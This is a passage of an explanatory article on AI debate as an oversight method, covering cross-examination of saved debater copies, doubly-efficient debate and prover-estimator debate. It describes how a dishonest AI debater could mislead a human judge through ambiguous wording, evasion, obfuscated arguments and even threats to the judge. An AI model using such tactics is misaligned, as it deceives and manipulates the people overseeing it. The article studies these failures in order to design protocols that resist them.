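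Some true answers are hard to support with quotes. Khan and colleagues found that in 26% of the debates that human judges got wrong, quotes could not easily demonstrate the correct answer. In 14%, the answer required a large inference or a guess beyond the text. In such cases, the dishonest debater needs only one suggestive line, while the honest debater may have to explain how a character changes over an entire story.

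A dishonest debater can also avoid contradiction by staying vague. If it claims only that the captain "was not entirely loyal", a scene in which he risks his life for the crew doesn't refute the claim, because the debater can reply that it meant his loyalty to the ship's owners. Although the software has verified the quote from that scene, the judge still doesn't know exactly what claim the quote was supposed to disprove.

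## How does cross-examination stop a debater from dodging the question?

A debater who says that the captain "was not entirely loyal" can wait for an objection and then decide what the phrase meant. Cross-examination is designed to prevent this by letting the opponent question a saved copy of the debater, restored to the moment just after it made the statement. The copy has no access to the objection, so it can't use the objection to choose a convenient meaning.

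The rule came out of an OpenAI project in which people played the AI debaters. *Writeup*, an early 2020 report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the debates they ran in the second half of 2019 and the tricks that dishonest debaters used.

### Physics puzzles before lay judges

The debaters argued about puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*, which require little mathematics but a careful grasp of the concepts. In one puzzle, an ice cube with a large air bubble in it floats in water, and the question is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. The judges could read the whole question, but they knew much less physics than the debaters. The team had also tried debates about texts that the judge couldn't see, but preferred physics because its concepts were unfamiliar and confusing to the judge.

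At first, the debaters wrote free text in turns of up to 350 characters. The team planned to show the transcripts to many online workers and compare their accuracy with that of people who read only one explanation, which might be right or wrong. The workers tended to rush, so the team switched to better judges who could talk to the debaters. The debates failed too often even when very smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

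The team then changed its goal from small improvements over a baseline to having judges find the correct answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes of reading.

### Evasion, and a format to prevent it

In the free-text debates, dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended to misunderstand them or called them too vague to answer. In one debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice were denser in some places than in others. The dishonest debater asked what "varying density" meant and added a new question. Judges lost track of which objections a debater had answered. In many debates, both sides repeated their most appealing points instead of narrowing the dispute to a single disagreement.

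A more careful reader might not have done better. In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes gave the example of two physicists who each say the other has made a mistake. Someone who doesn't know physics can't tell which alleged mistake to look into, however closely they read. The debaters do know, so the rules should let them point the judge to the right one.

The team therefore replaced free text with rounds. In each round, both debaters simultaneously write two to four short claims supporting their positions, limited to 250 characters in total. Each then objects to parts of the other's argument. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it, and one challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. The winner of the last round wins the debate, so the judge can concentrate on one narrow claim.

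In the early 2020 rules, the dishonest debater chose which objection to pursue, because the team wanted to test the worst case. In *Debate update*, a December 2020 follow-up, Barnes and Christiano instead deducted a small part of a debater's score for each choice. Suppose a win is worth 1 point and each choice loses the debater 0.05. An honest debater who needs four choices to reach the flaw loses 0.2 and still gains 0.8 overall. A dishonest debater can also use choices to stall, but never earns back the lost points because they won't find a flaw in a sound argument.

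### One word with two meanings

The new format made another trick easier. Suppose Bob wants to prove a false conclusion Y. He claims that X is true and that X implies Y, using an ambiguous phrase for X. On one reading, X is true but doesn't imply Y, and on the other, it implies Y but is false. Bob adopts the first reading if Alice objects that X is false, and the second if she objects that X doesn't imply Y. Because each round deals with only one of the two claims, a judge can find both defences reasonable without noticing that they are incompatible.

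This happened in a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over.

A made-up example shows why this sounds right. Suppose the ice weighs 900 grams and has a volume of 1,000 cm³, and the bubble adds 500 cm³ near the bottom. A floating object displaces its own weight in water, so the ice displaces 900 cm³. At first, 500 cm³ of air and 400 cm³ of ice are below the waterline. Once the air has gone, the ice still weighs 900 grams and displaces 900 cm³, but everything below the waterline is now ice.

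| Meaning of "the iceberg's displacement" | Before the air escapes | Afterwards | Does it increase? | Would an increase raise the water level? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the ice below the waterline | 400 cm³ | 900 cm³ | Yes | Not necessarily |
| The ice and air below the waterline | 900 cm³ | 900 cm³ | No | Yes |

Neither meaning supports the whole argument. The water level doesn't change when the air escapes, and it doesn't change when the ice melts either, because 900 grams of ice become exactly 900 cm³ of water.

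The honest debater would struggle to explain all this in 250 characters to a judge who has never thought about displacement. Asking Bob what he means works if there are only two possible meanings, but Barnes and colleagues list several more for this phrase, depending on what "weight" means and whether the displaced air counts. Each clarification takes up some of the judge's limited attention and may introduce another ambiguous word. The judge can't simply penalise ambiguity, because an honest debater with so little space will be ambiguous too.

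Barnes first considered making the debaters write down every claim they might need before the debate began. This would have extended the precommitment rule from the digit experiment to a whole argument. But nobody can list the answers to every question an opponent might ask. Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory, suggested putting the question to a version of the debater that doesn't know what the debater learned later. A debater then only has to commit to the details that the opponent asks about.

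### A worked exchange

Bob, the dishonest debater, has just claimed that the water spills over because the displacement increases. Before Alice chooses her objection, she asks for a copy of Bob from that moment. Her question and the copy's answer may each have up to 200 characters. She asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" means the volume of ice and air below the waterline, or only the volume of ice.

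The copy's goal is for Bob to win, but it can't tell which answer would help him, because that depends on what Alice will deny. The best answer is "only ice" if she is going to deny that the displacement increases, and "ice and air" if she is going to deny that the water spills over.

Suppose the copy answers "only ice". Alice accepts that the ice displaces more than before but objects to the next step, because the ice has only replaced the air. In the next round, Bob replies that he meant the total displacement, and that if the total increases, the water has to go somewhere. Alice then shows the judge the copy's answer. The judge now has one statement from Bob that he counted only the ice and another that he counted the air as well, and needs no physics to notice that they conflict.

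Now suppose the copy answers "ice and air". Alice attacks the claim that the displacement increases, since the total is 900 cm³ both before and after. If Bob switches to the ice alone, she can show the judge the same kind of contradiction. If he sticks to the copy's answer, whichever one it gave, he has to defend one definite false claim, which is the purpose of the format.

The copy could also answer at random. The rules let Alice ask the same question about ten times and show the judge whichever answer she likes. If each answer is a coin toss, the chance that all ten agree is 1 in 512, so she will almost certainly get one that contradicts what Bob says later. If the copy refuses to answer, she can rephrase the question and then show the judge the refusals. Barnes and colleagues expect an evasive debater to be unable to use any claim it wouldn't commit to, but they accept that some mixture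 of evasion and inconsistency might still beat the rule.

The judge reads only the answers that a debater chooses to present, so the questioning takes none of the judge's time. In the debate about a long computation, Alice had to state the memory's contents at the halfway point. If the memory is too large for the judge to read, a liar can only describe it vaguely, and can later fit the description to whichever half of the computation is under attack. With cross-examination, the opponent can ask a saved copy of the liar about any single bit of the memory, which commits the liar to a complete memory that nobody writes out. Barnes and colleagues report a proof that, for debaters with unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends the class of questions debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes questions whose proofs are exponentially long.

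### What the remedy needs

Developers can save an AI model's state and restore it later, but a human witness remembers what she has said and what has happened since, so she can often guess why a lawyer is asking a question and answer accordingly. American policy debate, a school and university competition, has the same limitation. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a forum post from May 2026, describes how speakers answer questions for three minutes after each opening speech. They can commit themselves to an answer, but they know everything that has happened so far.

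Police questioning two suspects in separate rooms is a closer comparison. The suspects want to protect each other but can't hear each other's answers. Like a debater and its copies, they may have agreed on a story beforehand. But a debater can only do this by settling the details of its argument before it speaks, and the opponent can then attack those details.

Alice also has to know which of Bob's phrases to ask about. The proposal assumes that she knows whatever Bob knows, because the same model plays both sides. Identical training isn't quite enough to ensure this, since each side could spend all its effort on its own case. Barnes told Filan that the two sides would also share activations, the internal values a model computes while processing text, so Alice could predict what Bob's copy would say.

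Bob wants his copies to agree with him without Alice being able to predict their answers, but Alice is a copy too. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are copies and a team loses if its members make different moves. Any method one team could use to coordinate its moves is also available to the other. The researchers suspect that the game has no equilibrium. That would be a serious problem, because the case for honesty in debate assumes that self-play reaches one.

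Finally, the judge has to recognise the contradiction and decide the debate on it. The team told judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest, so a debater should lose if there was compelling evidence that it had misled them. This works if one side is honest. Early in training, both may be lying, and Barnes and colleagues worry that the judge would then not reliably reward the one who lies less. A reader of their post replied that the more frequent liar would usually be caught first, provided that judges punish lies even when the liar calls the point irrelevant. In her interview with Filan, Barnes added that a debater might persuade the judge to ignore the rules altogether, for example by threatening them with terrible suffering if they choose the other side.

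### Substitutes for copying people, and objections

The project's debaters were people, so it had to imitate copying. In the first method, a debater who was surprised by an opponent's answer could take the debate back to the original statement. The opponent then confirmed what they had meant by it, and the two replayed the debate from there. This relied on good faith, because a losing debater could keep going back.

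In the other method, each debater has a partner who leaves the room. If Alice suspects that Bob has changed his meaning, his partner comes back, reads the debate only up to the disputed statement and answers the question Bob was asked. Alice's partner then reads the whole debate with both answers and guesses which one came from Bob's partner. If the guess is right, Alice's team wins. The researchers hadn't tested this method when they published it, and readers soon found problems.

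A blind guess is right half of the time, so a team with a 20% chance of persuading the judge would do better to make a baseless challenge, even if a wrong guess lost the debate. A challenge also lets the challenger's partner read the whole debate, including moves they weren't supposed to know about. One reader suggested dropping this partner and asking a yes-or-no question instead. Alice would win if Bob and his partner gave different answers.

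The same reader saw that this could hurt honest teams, because two honest people might disagree about an obscure question, such as whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. Another reader pointed out an advantage of having a partner judge whether two answers differ. A program that compares words would treat "dog" and "canine" as different answers, but a person who understands the context would usually treat them as the same. Bob and his partner could also agree to always say "yes", but Alice could then word her question so that "yes" damaged Bob's case.

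Honest debaters may also use one term in two ways. In a calculation, x might stand for 2 at first and for 4 after someone has squared it. The reader who raised this thought that showing the context would probably make the meaning clear. A saved copy does see everything up to its statement, but the rule about repeated questions adds a risk. If an honest copy words its answer badly 5% of the time, ten independent attempts have a 40% chance of producing at least one bad answer, and the opponent can show the judge only that one. Showing the judge all ten would make it clear that the bad answer was unusual.

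### Misleading frameworks and unclear truth

Cross-examination can establish what a debater meant, but a debater can still mislead with claims that are clear and true. Barnes and colleagues saw dishonest debaters break a problem down in the wrong way and then make claims that were each true but together led to the wrong answer. Alice can't win by objecting to any single claim. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a question to every round about which answer is better, given everything both sides have said in that round. Alice can continue the debate on that question and explain why Bob's true claims don't support his conclusion.

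Cross-examination protects only the answer under debate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows, in a formal model with cross-examination, that a debater can slant its claims slightly, tell the judge something about an unrelated matter, and still win with the correct answer.

Some claims are neither clearly true nor clearly false. The standard example is "the king of France is bald", since France has no king. The project therefore asked judges which of two answers was better instead of whether a claim was true. This also helps with answers that are true but unhelpful. Filan gave the example of someone who wants to know where he lives and asks whether he is Australian. He grew up in Australia but lives in the United States, so "yes" would be correct but would suggest the wrong country. But which answer is "better" depends on what the judge cares about.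 Barnes noted that policy debaters sometimes argue that the judge has a moral duty to vote for them, whatever the facts.

Debaters may also be uncertain. If a claim is 98% likely to be true and Bob says 99.99%, a judge who rewards whoever was closer to the outcome will prefer Bob to an honest opponent 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore scored probabilities by how much evidence the outcome provides for one debater over the other. Using base-2 logarithms, Bob gains 0.03 points if the claim is true and loses 7.6 if it is false, so on average he ends up about 0.12 points behind his opponent.

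### Missing evidence

Barnes and colleagues wrote that cross-examination "seems to help in practice", based on several examples. They didn't report judge accuracy with and without it, and the 90% figure was a target. In August 2020, Barnes invited people who were good at deception to try to beat trained honest debaters (*Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*). Judges would have five minutes to read the final round. She expected honest debaters to win if they understood their answer and had practised, but the post gives no results. Barnes and Christiano later listed cross-examination as the solution to ambiguity, again without measuring its effect on verdicts.

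More recent experiments mostly don't test cross-examination of a debater who hasn't seen the rest of the debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges could question two GPT-4o debaters between rounds, but the debaters had followed the whole debate and could adapt their answers to it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the debaters argued for three rounds before a verdict. Khan and colleagues found that judges who could ask questions did no better than judges who read a finished transcript, but those questions also went to debaters who remembered the whole debate.

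*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a forum post about debates on code and logic, gives some reason to doubt that later exchanges matter much for the verdict. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and removing the rebuttals barely changed the judge's accuracy score in the pairings tested. The post doesn't rule out that rebuttals help during training. Cross-examination might also help mainly during training, by teaching debaters not to make claims they would have to reinterpret later, but these experiments didn't test that.

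The rule also works only if Alice can find the step that is false under the meaning Bob has committed to. By the end of 2020, the project had found dishonest arguments in which she couldn't.

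## What if an argument is false but nobody can find the flaw?

A dishonest debater can support a false answer with a large number of steps, which Barnes and Christiano called an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know the answer is false, so they know at least one step must be wrong. But neither can tell which one, not even the dishonest debater, and there are too many steps to check them all.

### One flaw in a thousand steps

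Suppose Alice defends a false answer with an argument of 1,000 steps, all of which must be true for her conclusion to follow. Exactly one step is false. Bob knows the answer is wrong, but every step looks equally plausible to him. If the judge has time to check only ten steps, Bob has to pick them at random, and they will include the false step 1% of the time. If the judge accepts any argument that survives the checks, Alice wins 99% of the time.

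The judge learns almost nothing from ten successful checks, because almost every step in Alice's argument is true, and a sound argument would pass the same checks. The table assumes the judge starts out undecided between a sound argument and one with a single flaw.

| Steps checked | Chance of finding the flaw, if there is one | Confidence that the argument is sound, if every check succeeds |
|---|---|---|
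| 10 | 1% | 50.3% |
| 100 | 10% | 52.6% |
| 500 | 50% | 66.7% |
| 900 | 90% | 90.9% |

These figures also assume the judge never makes a mistake. A judge who wrongly rejects 1% of true steps would find fault with almost 10% of sound arguments after ten checks, which is nearly ten times the chance of finding Alice's real flaw.

Listening to the debaters doesn't help either. Bob can only say there is a flaw somewhere, and a dishonest critic can say the same about a sound argument of the same length. If the judge accepts whatever nobody has refuted, Alice wins with a false answer, but if the judge rejects whatever the opponent doubts, a liar can defeat any long, true argument by claiming it contains a mistake. Barnes and Christiano saw no way for a judge to tell the honest critic from the dishonest one.

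### How to build one

Alice can produce such an argument without a brilliant deception. In Barnes and Christiano's recipe, she picks a subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if her answer is wrong. The subclaim should also sound like something an honest debater would say. She then claims that the subclaim is true and that it implies her answer, and defends both claims in the same way.

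They show with formal logic why this works. Let F be the false answer and A a statement that both debaters consider 50% likely. Alice claims both A and A → F, meaning "if A, then F". Logicians count an if-then statement as false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Because F is false, A → F is false if A is true, and true if A is false. Exactly one of Alice's two claims is therefore wrong, and neither debater knows which.

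Alice now supports A with two new claims that use another uncertain statement, B. She supports A → F in the same way, using a third uncertain statement, C. This gives her four claims, only one of which is false.

| If the facts are | The only false claim is |
|---|---|
| A false, B true | B → A |
| A false, B false | (B → A) → A |
| A true, C true | C → (A → F) |
| A true, C false | (C → (A → F)) → (A → F) |

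If A, B and C are independent, each claim has a 25% chance of being the false one. Every further round doubles the number of claims, so after ten rounds there are 1,024, each with about a 0.1% chance of being false. Alice doesn't have to write them all down. She only splits the claim that Bob attacks, so she writes ten pairs of claims in ten rounds. To reach the flaw, Bob would have to guess correctly ten times in a row, with a 50% chance each time.

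### A number that nobody can factor

Both debaters can know that a flaw exists without being able to find it, as an example from cryptography shows. If n is an odd prime, 2ⁿ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. For n = 15, 2¹⁴ is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4. So 15 isn't prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 3 and 5. Computers use more elaborate tests of this kind to show quickly that a number hundreds of digits long isn't prime. Finding its factors can be so hard that the security of RSA encryption depends on that difficulty.

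RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the range of possible factors into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob runs a primality test and learns that she is wrong, but he can't tell which interval to challenge. If he could always tell which half of the range contains a factor, he would find one after about a thousand choices, and nobody knows how to factor such a large number efficiently on an ordinary computer.

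Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a debate. Bob can prove that the test works. Alice may reply that his proof must contain a mistake she can't find, but mistakes in such a proof are much easier to find than the factors of RSA-2048. If Bob can convince the judge of this, Alice's failure to find a mistake is good evidence that there isn't one, whereas Bob's failure to find a factor isn't good evidence that no factor exists. Barnes and Christiano worry about arguments where no such difference in difficulty is visible. They point out that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

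### The physics debates

Barnes and Christiano's team wrote obfuscated arguments for its physics debates about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string, and thought it could write one for every physics question it was studying. It laid out each argument as a tree, in which the answer to a question depended on the answers to several smaller questions. The researchers saw no easy way to find the flaw without reading every node. At the early branches, they couldn't tell which half of the tree contained it. A reader noticed that the honest debater in the ball problem gave the same probabilities as someone who knew only that the conclusion was false and spread the doubt evenly over the parts.

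The honest arguments looked uncomfortably similar to the false ones. The team wrote out parts of two honest arguments for comparison, and each had around 30 nodes with less than half of the tree complete. At the ends of the branches, the two sides often disagreed only slightly, and the largest gap was between a claim of almost 100% and one of 96%. A judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano considered probably unreasonable. In an honest argument about three icebergs, one node was so hard to support that the honest debater would probably have lost if the judge had ruled on it. The debater would have had to restructure that part around all the forces acting on the ice.

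Dishonest debaters also used the tactic in debates without a fixed structure, but it was less clear how much it helped them there, because they already had easier tricks, such as being ambiguous and changing the subject.

The evidence for this strong claim is weak. Barnes told Filan in 2021 that the team had come up with some of these arguments, "eyeballed them" and judged that a practised debater could produce them in general. She said they hadn't robustly shown this by experiment and that others needn't be convinced. The team published the trees, but no figures on how often such arguments beat an expert opponent.

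### The assumption that fails

The 2018 theorem assumes unlimited computing power. Bob could then try every possible factor of RSA-2048, or read every node of every tree, so he would always know which claim to attack. Li and colleagues note that finding the flawed subclaims may take far more computation than Alice needed to produce them. The method can therefore fail even with a perfect judge and equally strong debaters.

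Irving and others had raised this problem years earlier as a theoretical possibility. The new observation in 2020 was that dishonest people could often create the problem in ordinary language. A dishonest debater can divide up the question so that even a capable model's concepts don't help it find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano had hoped those concepts would let the model go straight to the relevant part of an enormous argument.

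They concluded that if the honest debater's computing power is limited, people can essentially trust only what the debater could verify with that power. If the debaters can do only polynomial-time computation, the questions that debate can settle shrink from PSPACE to MA, the class of problems where a prover writes out a proof of manageable length and a checker with limited time and access to random numbers checks it. Debate would then have little advantage left, because a developer who can run enough checks could have both debaters write out their whole arguments and use a model trained to imitate human judgment to look for flaws in them.

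The restriction matters because experts often know things they can't prove to a layperson in a reasonable time. Barnes gave Filan the example of a model that relies on a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. To defend the rule, the model could state how well it worked on each half of the training data and invite its opponent to challenge the false figure. But neither debater would remember the data well enough to identify it. A true claim about experience can therefore be as hard to check as an obfuscated lie.

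Cross-examination doesn't solve the problem, because it catches debaters who change their story, and Alice doesn't have to change hers. Bob can ask saved copies of her whether a particular interval contains a factor, and every copy will say no. If he asks which step is most likely to be wrong, she can answer honestly that each has the same small chance. Committing her to these details doesn't help Bob, because he can't tell which one is false. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists obfuscated arguments as a problem that remains even with cross-examination, since the opponent can do no better than guess at random.

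### The obvious replies and what they cost

If judges distrusted all long arguments, they would rule out the honest physics arguments too. Length is also a poor measure of how hard an error is to find. Li and colleagues consider a claim that counts as true if most of the published papers on a subject support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them support her claim. If the claim is false, she must be wrong about at least 17 of those 66, and checking ten of them at random will expose her about 96% of the time. If she says that only 50 support it, a single error is enough to make the claim false, and ten random checks would find a lone error only 20% of the time.

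A better rule would therefore be to distrust arguments that one error can overturn. This protects the judge, but it also means distrusting the arguments for many true conclusions, since a mathematical proof or a long calculation usually depends on every step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) accept this limitation in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* because their protocol can't tell true arguments of this kind from false ones. An honest debater can still win by finding an argument for the same answer that no single error can overturn, if one exists.

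The judge could also place the burden of proof on whoever makes the argument. If Bob says there is a flaw, Alice loses unless she can show that there isn't. She then gains nothing from obfuscation, but a dishonest Bob can defeat, just by expressing doubt, any honest argument that is too long to check in full. In the 1,000-step example, an honest Alice would need 948 successful checks before an initially undecided judge was 95% confident in her argument. If both possible answers require long arguments, neither side can meet the burden and the debate produces no answer.

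A reader of Barnes and Christiano's post suggested a milder version. Each debater would first write out a complete argument in language the judge understands, and the opponent could then quote any passage that was unsupported or contradictory. Barnes replied that this is close to how she imagined people would run debates in practice, but that it works only if the argument is short enough to write down. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the problem with an AI system that writes software, which would have to document how and why every piece of its code works, in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism in advance. Debate was meant to avoid this by examining only the part in dispute.

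Another reader proposed a debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated, and Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step. In the factoring example, such a debate would probably work, because Bob can explain why factors are hard to find. In physics, an expert may have only a feeling, from having solved many problems, that an approach is needlessly messy. Barnes told Filan that she might find an argument about mechanics fishy because arguments about energy are usually simpler, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like. If judges accepted such feelings as evidence, liars could cite them against honest arguments.

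Even honest debaters may have to argue for a conclusion differently from how they reached it, though the mismatch might seem suspicious. For example, a physicist who solved a puzzle with a shortcut has to either justify the shortcut to the judge or lay out the long version without it.

Bob can also offer a rival argument for the correct answer. Since the two conclusions contradict each other, at least one of the arguments must be flawed. If Bob's argument has only 20 steps, the judge can check all of them and ignore Alice's 1,000. But if his also has 1,000 steps, and the judge checks ten steps of each argument and finds no errors, those checks favour neither side. A judge who always preferred the shorter argument would choose the wrong answer whenever the correct one needed a longer argument.

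A stronger honest debater would find more flaws, but the dishonest debater would also become stronger. Suppose both improve, and Bob can check 1,000 steps instead of ten. In the logic example, Alice needs only seven more rounds to go from 1,024 claims to 131,072, which brings his chance of finding the flaw back below 1%.

In a 2024 forum discussion, one researcher suggested giving the two sides unequal computing power and checking whether the verdict depended on which side had more. He thought mild obfuscation was common, for example when a debater presents the best plan it has found but suspects that more work would reveal a better one. A stronger opponent could then find the better plan. This method doesn't help with factoring, where a large increase in effort may still produce nothing. It also helps little with a complex but sound argument, because the stronger critic will find no flaw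 and the judge can't tell whether it would have found one if one existed.

### How common are such arguments?

Barnes and Christiano feared that their examples pointed to fairly general dishonest strategies. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are either short enough to check or robust enough to survive a few errors. One reader was surprised that an expert could generally defend a false claim in a way that an equally good expert couldn't fault, and wondered whether this was specific to physics. Barnes answered that the argument only has to look normal to the judge. The opposing expert may well find it suspicious, as long as they can't explain why. She hadn't systematically shown the arguments to other experts, and hoped somebody would. She also warned that AI models might be better than people at this strategy.

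In *Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate*, a January 2021 newsletter issue, Rohin Shah was unsure whether the problem would matter in practice. He thought researchers might be able to handle it with the techniques they use to make AI systems robust in general, but didn't say how.

Obfuscation may be difficult outside special cases. It has to spread the chance of error thinly over many steps. This is easy with the possible factors of a large number, because a test can prove that a factor exists without revealing where it is. On most subjects, a debater's knowledge is more connected. Someone who knows that a historical claim is false usually has some idea which dates or documents contradict it, and a long false story is likely to contradict itself. Obfuscation also needs a supply of subclaims that are each about as uncertain as a coin toss, even to an expert who knows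 that the conclusion is wrong.

Barnes has since become less certain. In 2025, she called it plausible that her recipe doesn't work for arbitrary claims, given fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is structured. She also suggested that the honest debaters in her experiments may have used the wrong tactics, and could have built stronger arguments from independent lines of evidence. But she thought exceptions were easy to find. For example, a model that learns to translate a language without seeing translated examples may translate a sentence correctly without having any compact argument for why the translation is right.

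Other researchers still consider the problem serious. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* calls it the main way a debate could fail to reach the answer that expanding the whole argument would give. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in the human debates and is a likely outcome of training in some settings. The evidence for this is the same small set of physics arguments, which experienced people wrote while looking for weaknesses in the rules. These examples show that people can write such arguments, but not how often a model would learn to write them.

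Later debate experiments haven't settled the question. In the hidden-story tests, a debater had a few hundred words to defend an answer about a short story, which leaves little room for an argument too large to search for flaws. Another researcher in the 2025 discussion thought that experiments since 2020 had been too underpowered to detect the problem, and wanted datasets designed to produce it. Barnes recommended using well-trained judges who spend a long time on each debate, and testing whether they reach the right answer very reliably. An experiment that only compares average accuracy with a baseline needs so many debates that each one has to be quick and shallow.

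## Can the rules be changed so that hidden flaws do not pay?

An obfuscated argument defeats Bob because he has to name the flaw and can't find it. Theorists have changed the rules in two ways to prevent this. One change requires Alice to write out her argument in enough detail that Bob can check it with about as much work as she put in. The other lets Bob say how doubtful each part is without having to find the flaw. Theorists have proofs for both changes, but both rule out some honest arguments.

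### Writing the whole argument down

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed having the debaters write down every step. In a doubly-efficient debate, the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the judge does far less work than either debater.

Their motivating example is a long legal contract, in which one misplaced comma can cost millions. Having experts read every contract a model writes during training would be too expensive. They aim to have people read only a few sentences, however long the contract is.

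The protocol treats a task as a list of instructions that a model can follow. Some instructions call for human judgment, such as deciding whether a clause is ambiguous. The debaters use what they learned in training to predict what people would say, so only the judge's own questions take up human time. The debate has three steps.

1. Alice follows the instructions and writes down the result of every step.
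2. Bob follows the same instructions and names one step that Alice got wrong, along with the earlier results it depends on.
3. The judge reads only those results and checks that step. Alice wins if it is correct, and Bob wins if it isn't.

Suppose the instructions say to keep a running total of the payments in a contract. Alice writes that the total was 4,150 after March, that April's payment is 900 and that the total after April is 4,950. Bob points to April. The judge adds 900 to 4,150, gets 5,050 and decides against Alice, without reading the rest of the contract.

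Bob can find this step because he has done the same calculation. At the first point where his record differs from Alice's, her new result is wrong even though her earlier ones are right. Alice can't hide a flaw in an argument too large to search, because she has to write the argument out. To defend the claim that RSA-2048 is prime by ruling out every possible factor, she would have to record every check, which would take far too long.

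The rules also allow cross-examination of separate copies of a debater. A copy that is asked about March doesn't know that April is in dispute, so Alice can't change the March total to make the April total add up. With cross-examination, the judge reads only what the disputed step depends on. Otherwise the theorem relies on the older method of repeatedly halving the calculation, and the judge has to read the entire memory at each halving, or about 20 times for a calculation of a million steps.

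### Choosing random numbers together

Irving and colleagues left open how to stop a debater from inventing convenient random events, such as a thousand heads in a row. Doubly-efficient debate prevents this by having both debaters choose the random numbers.

At each uncertain step, Alice first states the probability that the answer is "yes". A copy of each debater then picks a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's choice. The protocol adds the two numbers and keeps only the fractional part. If the result is no higher than Alice's probability, the answer for that step is "yes".

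For a fair coin, Alice states a 50% chance of heads. If her copy picks 0.90 and Bob's picks 0.35, the sum is 1.25. Dropping the 1 leaves 0.25, so the coin lands heads. As long as Bob's copy picks at random, the result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever Alice's copy picks. To get a thousand heads, Alice would have to claim each time that heads was almost certain, and Bob could challenge any of those claims.

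Human judgments can be uncertain too. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras imagine a researcher who asks a model to review the studies on whether caffeine helps students learn and leave out any with clear flaws. Alice leaves out a study and says there is a 75% chance that a person would call it flawed. If Bob objects, human raters examine it, and Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to 75%.

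Alice could still exaggerate many probabilities slightly. If she overstates each of 1,000 probabilities by a tenth of a percentage point, the judge may not notice any single exaggeration, but together they could change the answer. The theorem therefore requires a limit, K, on how sensitive the answer is. If the probability of each human judgment changes by at most δ, the probability of the final answer can change by at most Kδ. K is about 1 when the answer depends on a single judgment, but it can be as large as the number of steps when every step can change the answer.

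The number of human judgments needed grows with K², so the protocol saves human effort only if K is much smaller than the square root of the number of steps. For a million steps, K has to be well below 1,000.

This number can be very large even when it doesn't grow with the length of the task. With K = 1, the proof's version of the protocol requires the raters' share to match Alice's probability to within a sixth of a percentage point. Measuring the share that precisely takes about 20 million judgments of the disputed step. A tighter proof might show that far fewer are enough, but the theorem alone doesn't show that the protocol is practical.

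Under these conditions, the honest side wins at least 60% of the time, and developers can make the result more reliable by repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict. The researchers also checked a slightly different version of the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

### What doubly-efficient debate leaves out

The theorem covers only arguments that a model can write out in full and people could check completely given enough time. This excludes the exponentially long calculations that made the 2018 result striking. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras left open whether another protocol could handle arguments too long to write down while still giving the honest debater an efficient way to win.

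The debaters also have to predict human judgments very accurately, and the theorem uses those judgments as the standard of truth. It allows for random disagreement between people, but not for types of questions that most people get wrong. The researchers list both points as open problems.

### Estimating doubt instead of finding the flaw

In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues returned to splitting large claims into smaller ones. In their prover-estimator debate, Alice (the prover) splits the claim, and Bob (the estimator) now says how likely each part is to be true. The rules below come from the paper's July 2026 revision, which fixed an error in the main theorem of an earlier version.

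1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into parts.
3. Bob gives a probability for every possible combination of true and false parts.
4. Bob's new probabilities imply a probability for the whole claim. If it differs from his earlier one in the direction Alice named, she gains points. If it differs in the other direction, she loses points.
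5. Alice picks one part, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 for that part until it is small enough for the judge.
6. Alice says whether Bob's probability for this last part is too high or too low. The judge decides whether the part is true, and Alice gains or loses points according to how far off Bob was.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Alice has to choose a part and show that Bob has misjudged it, whereas in earlier protocols the opponent chose which part to attack.

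### A small example

The payments depend on the number of splits, d, and on a number ρ, which limits how easily errors in the parts can overturn the whole. The payment for Alice's first answer is 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the probability Bob assigned to that answer. Later checks have more weight, and the judge's final check has full weight.

Suppose the question is whether a water sample contains lead. Alice says yes and cites three lab results. The claim counts as true if at least two of them are correct, and all three are. There is one split, and ρ is 1.5. The payment for the first answer is therefore weighted by 1/1.5², or 0.44, and the consistency check by 1/1.5, or 0.67. Whenever she is asked, Alice says that Bob's probabilities are too low.

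| | Bob is honest | Bob lies, then tells the truth | Bob lies throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's probability for the whole claim | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| His probability for each lab result | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| What these imply for the whole claim | 100% | 100% | 40% |
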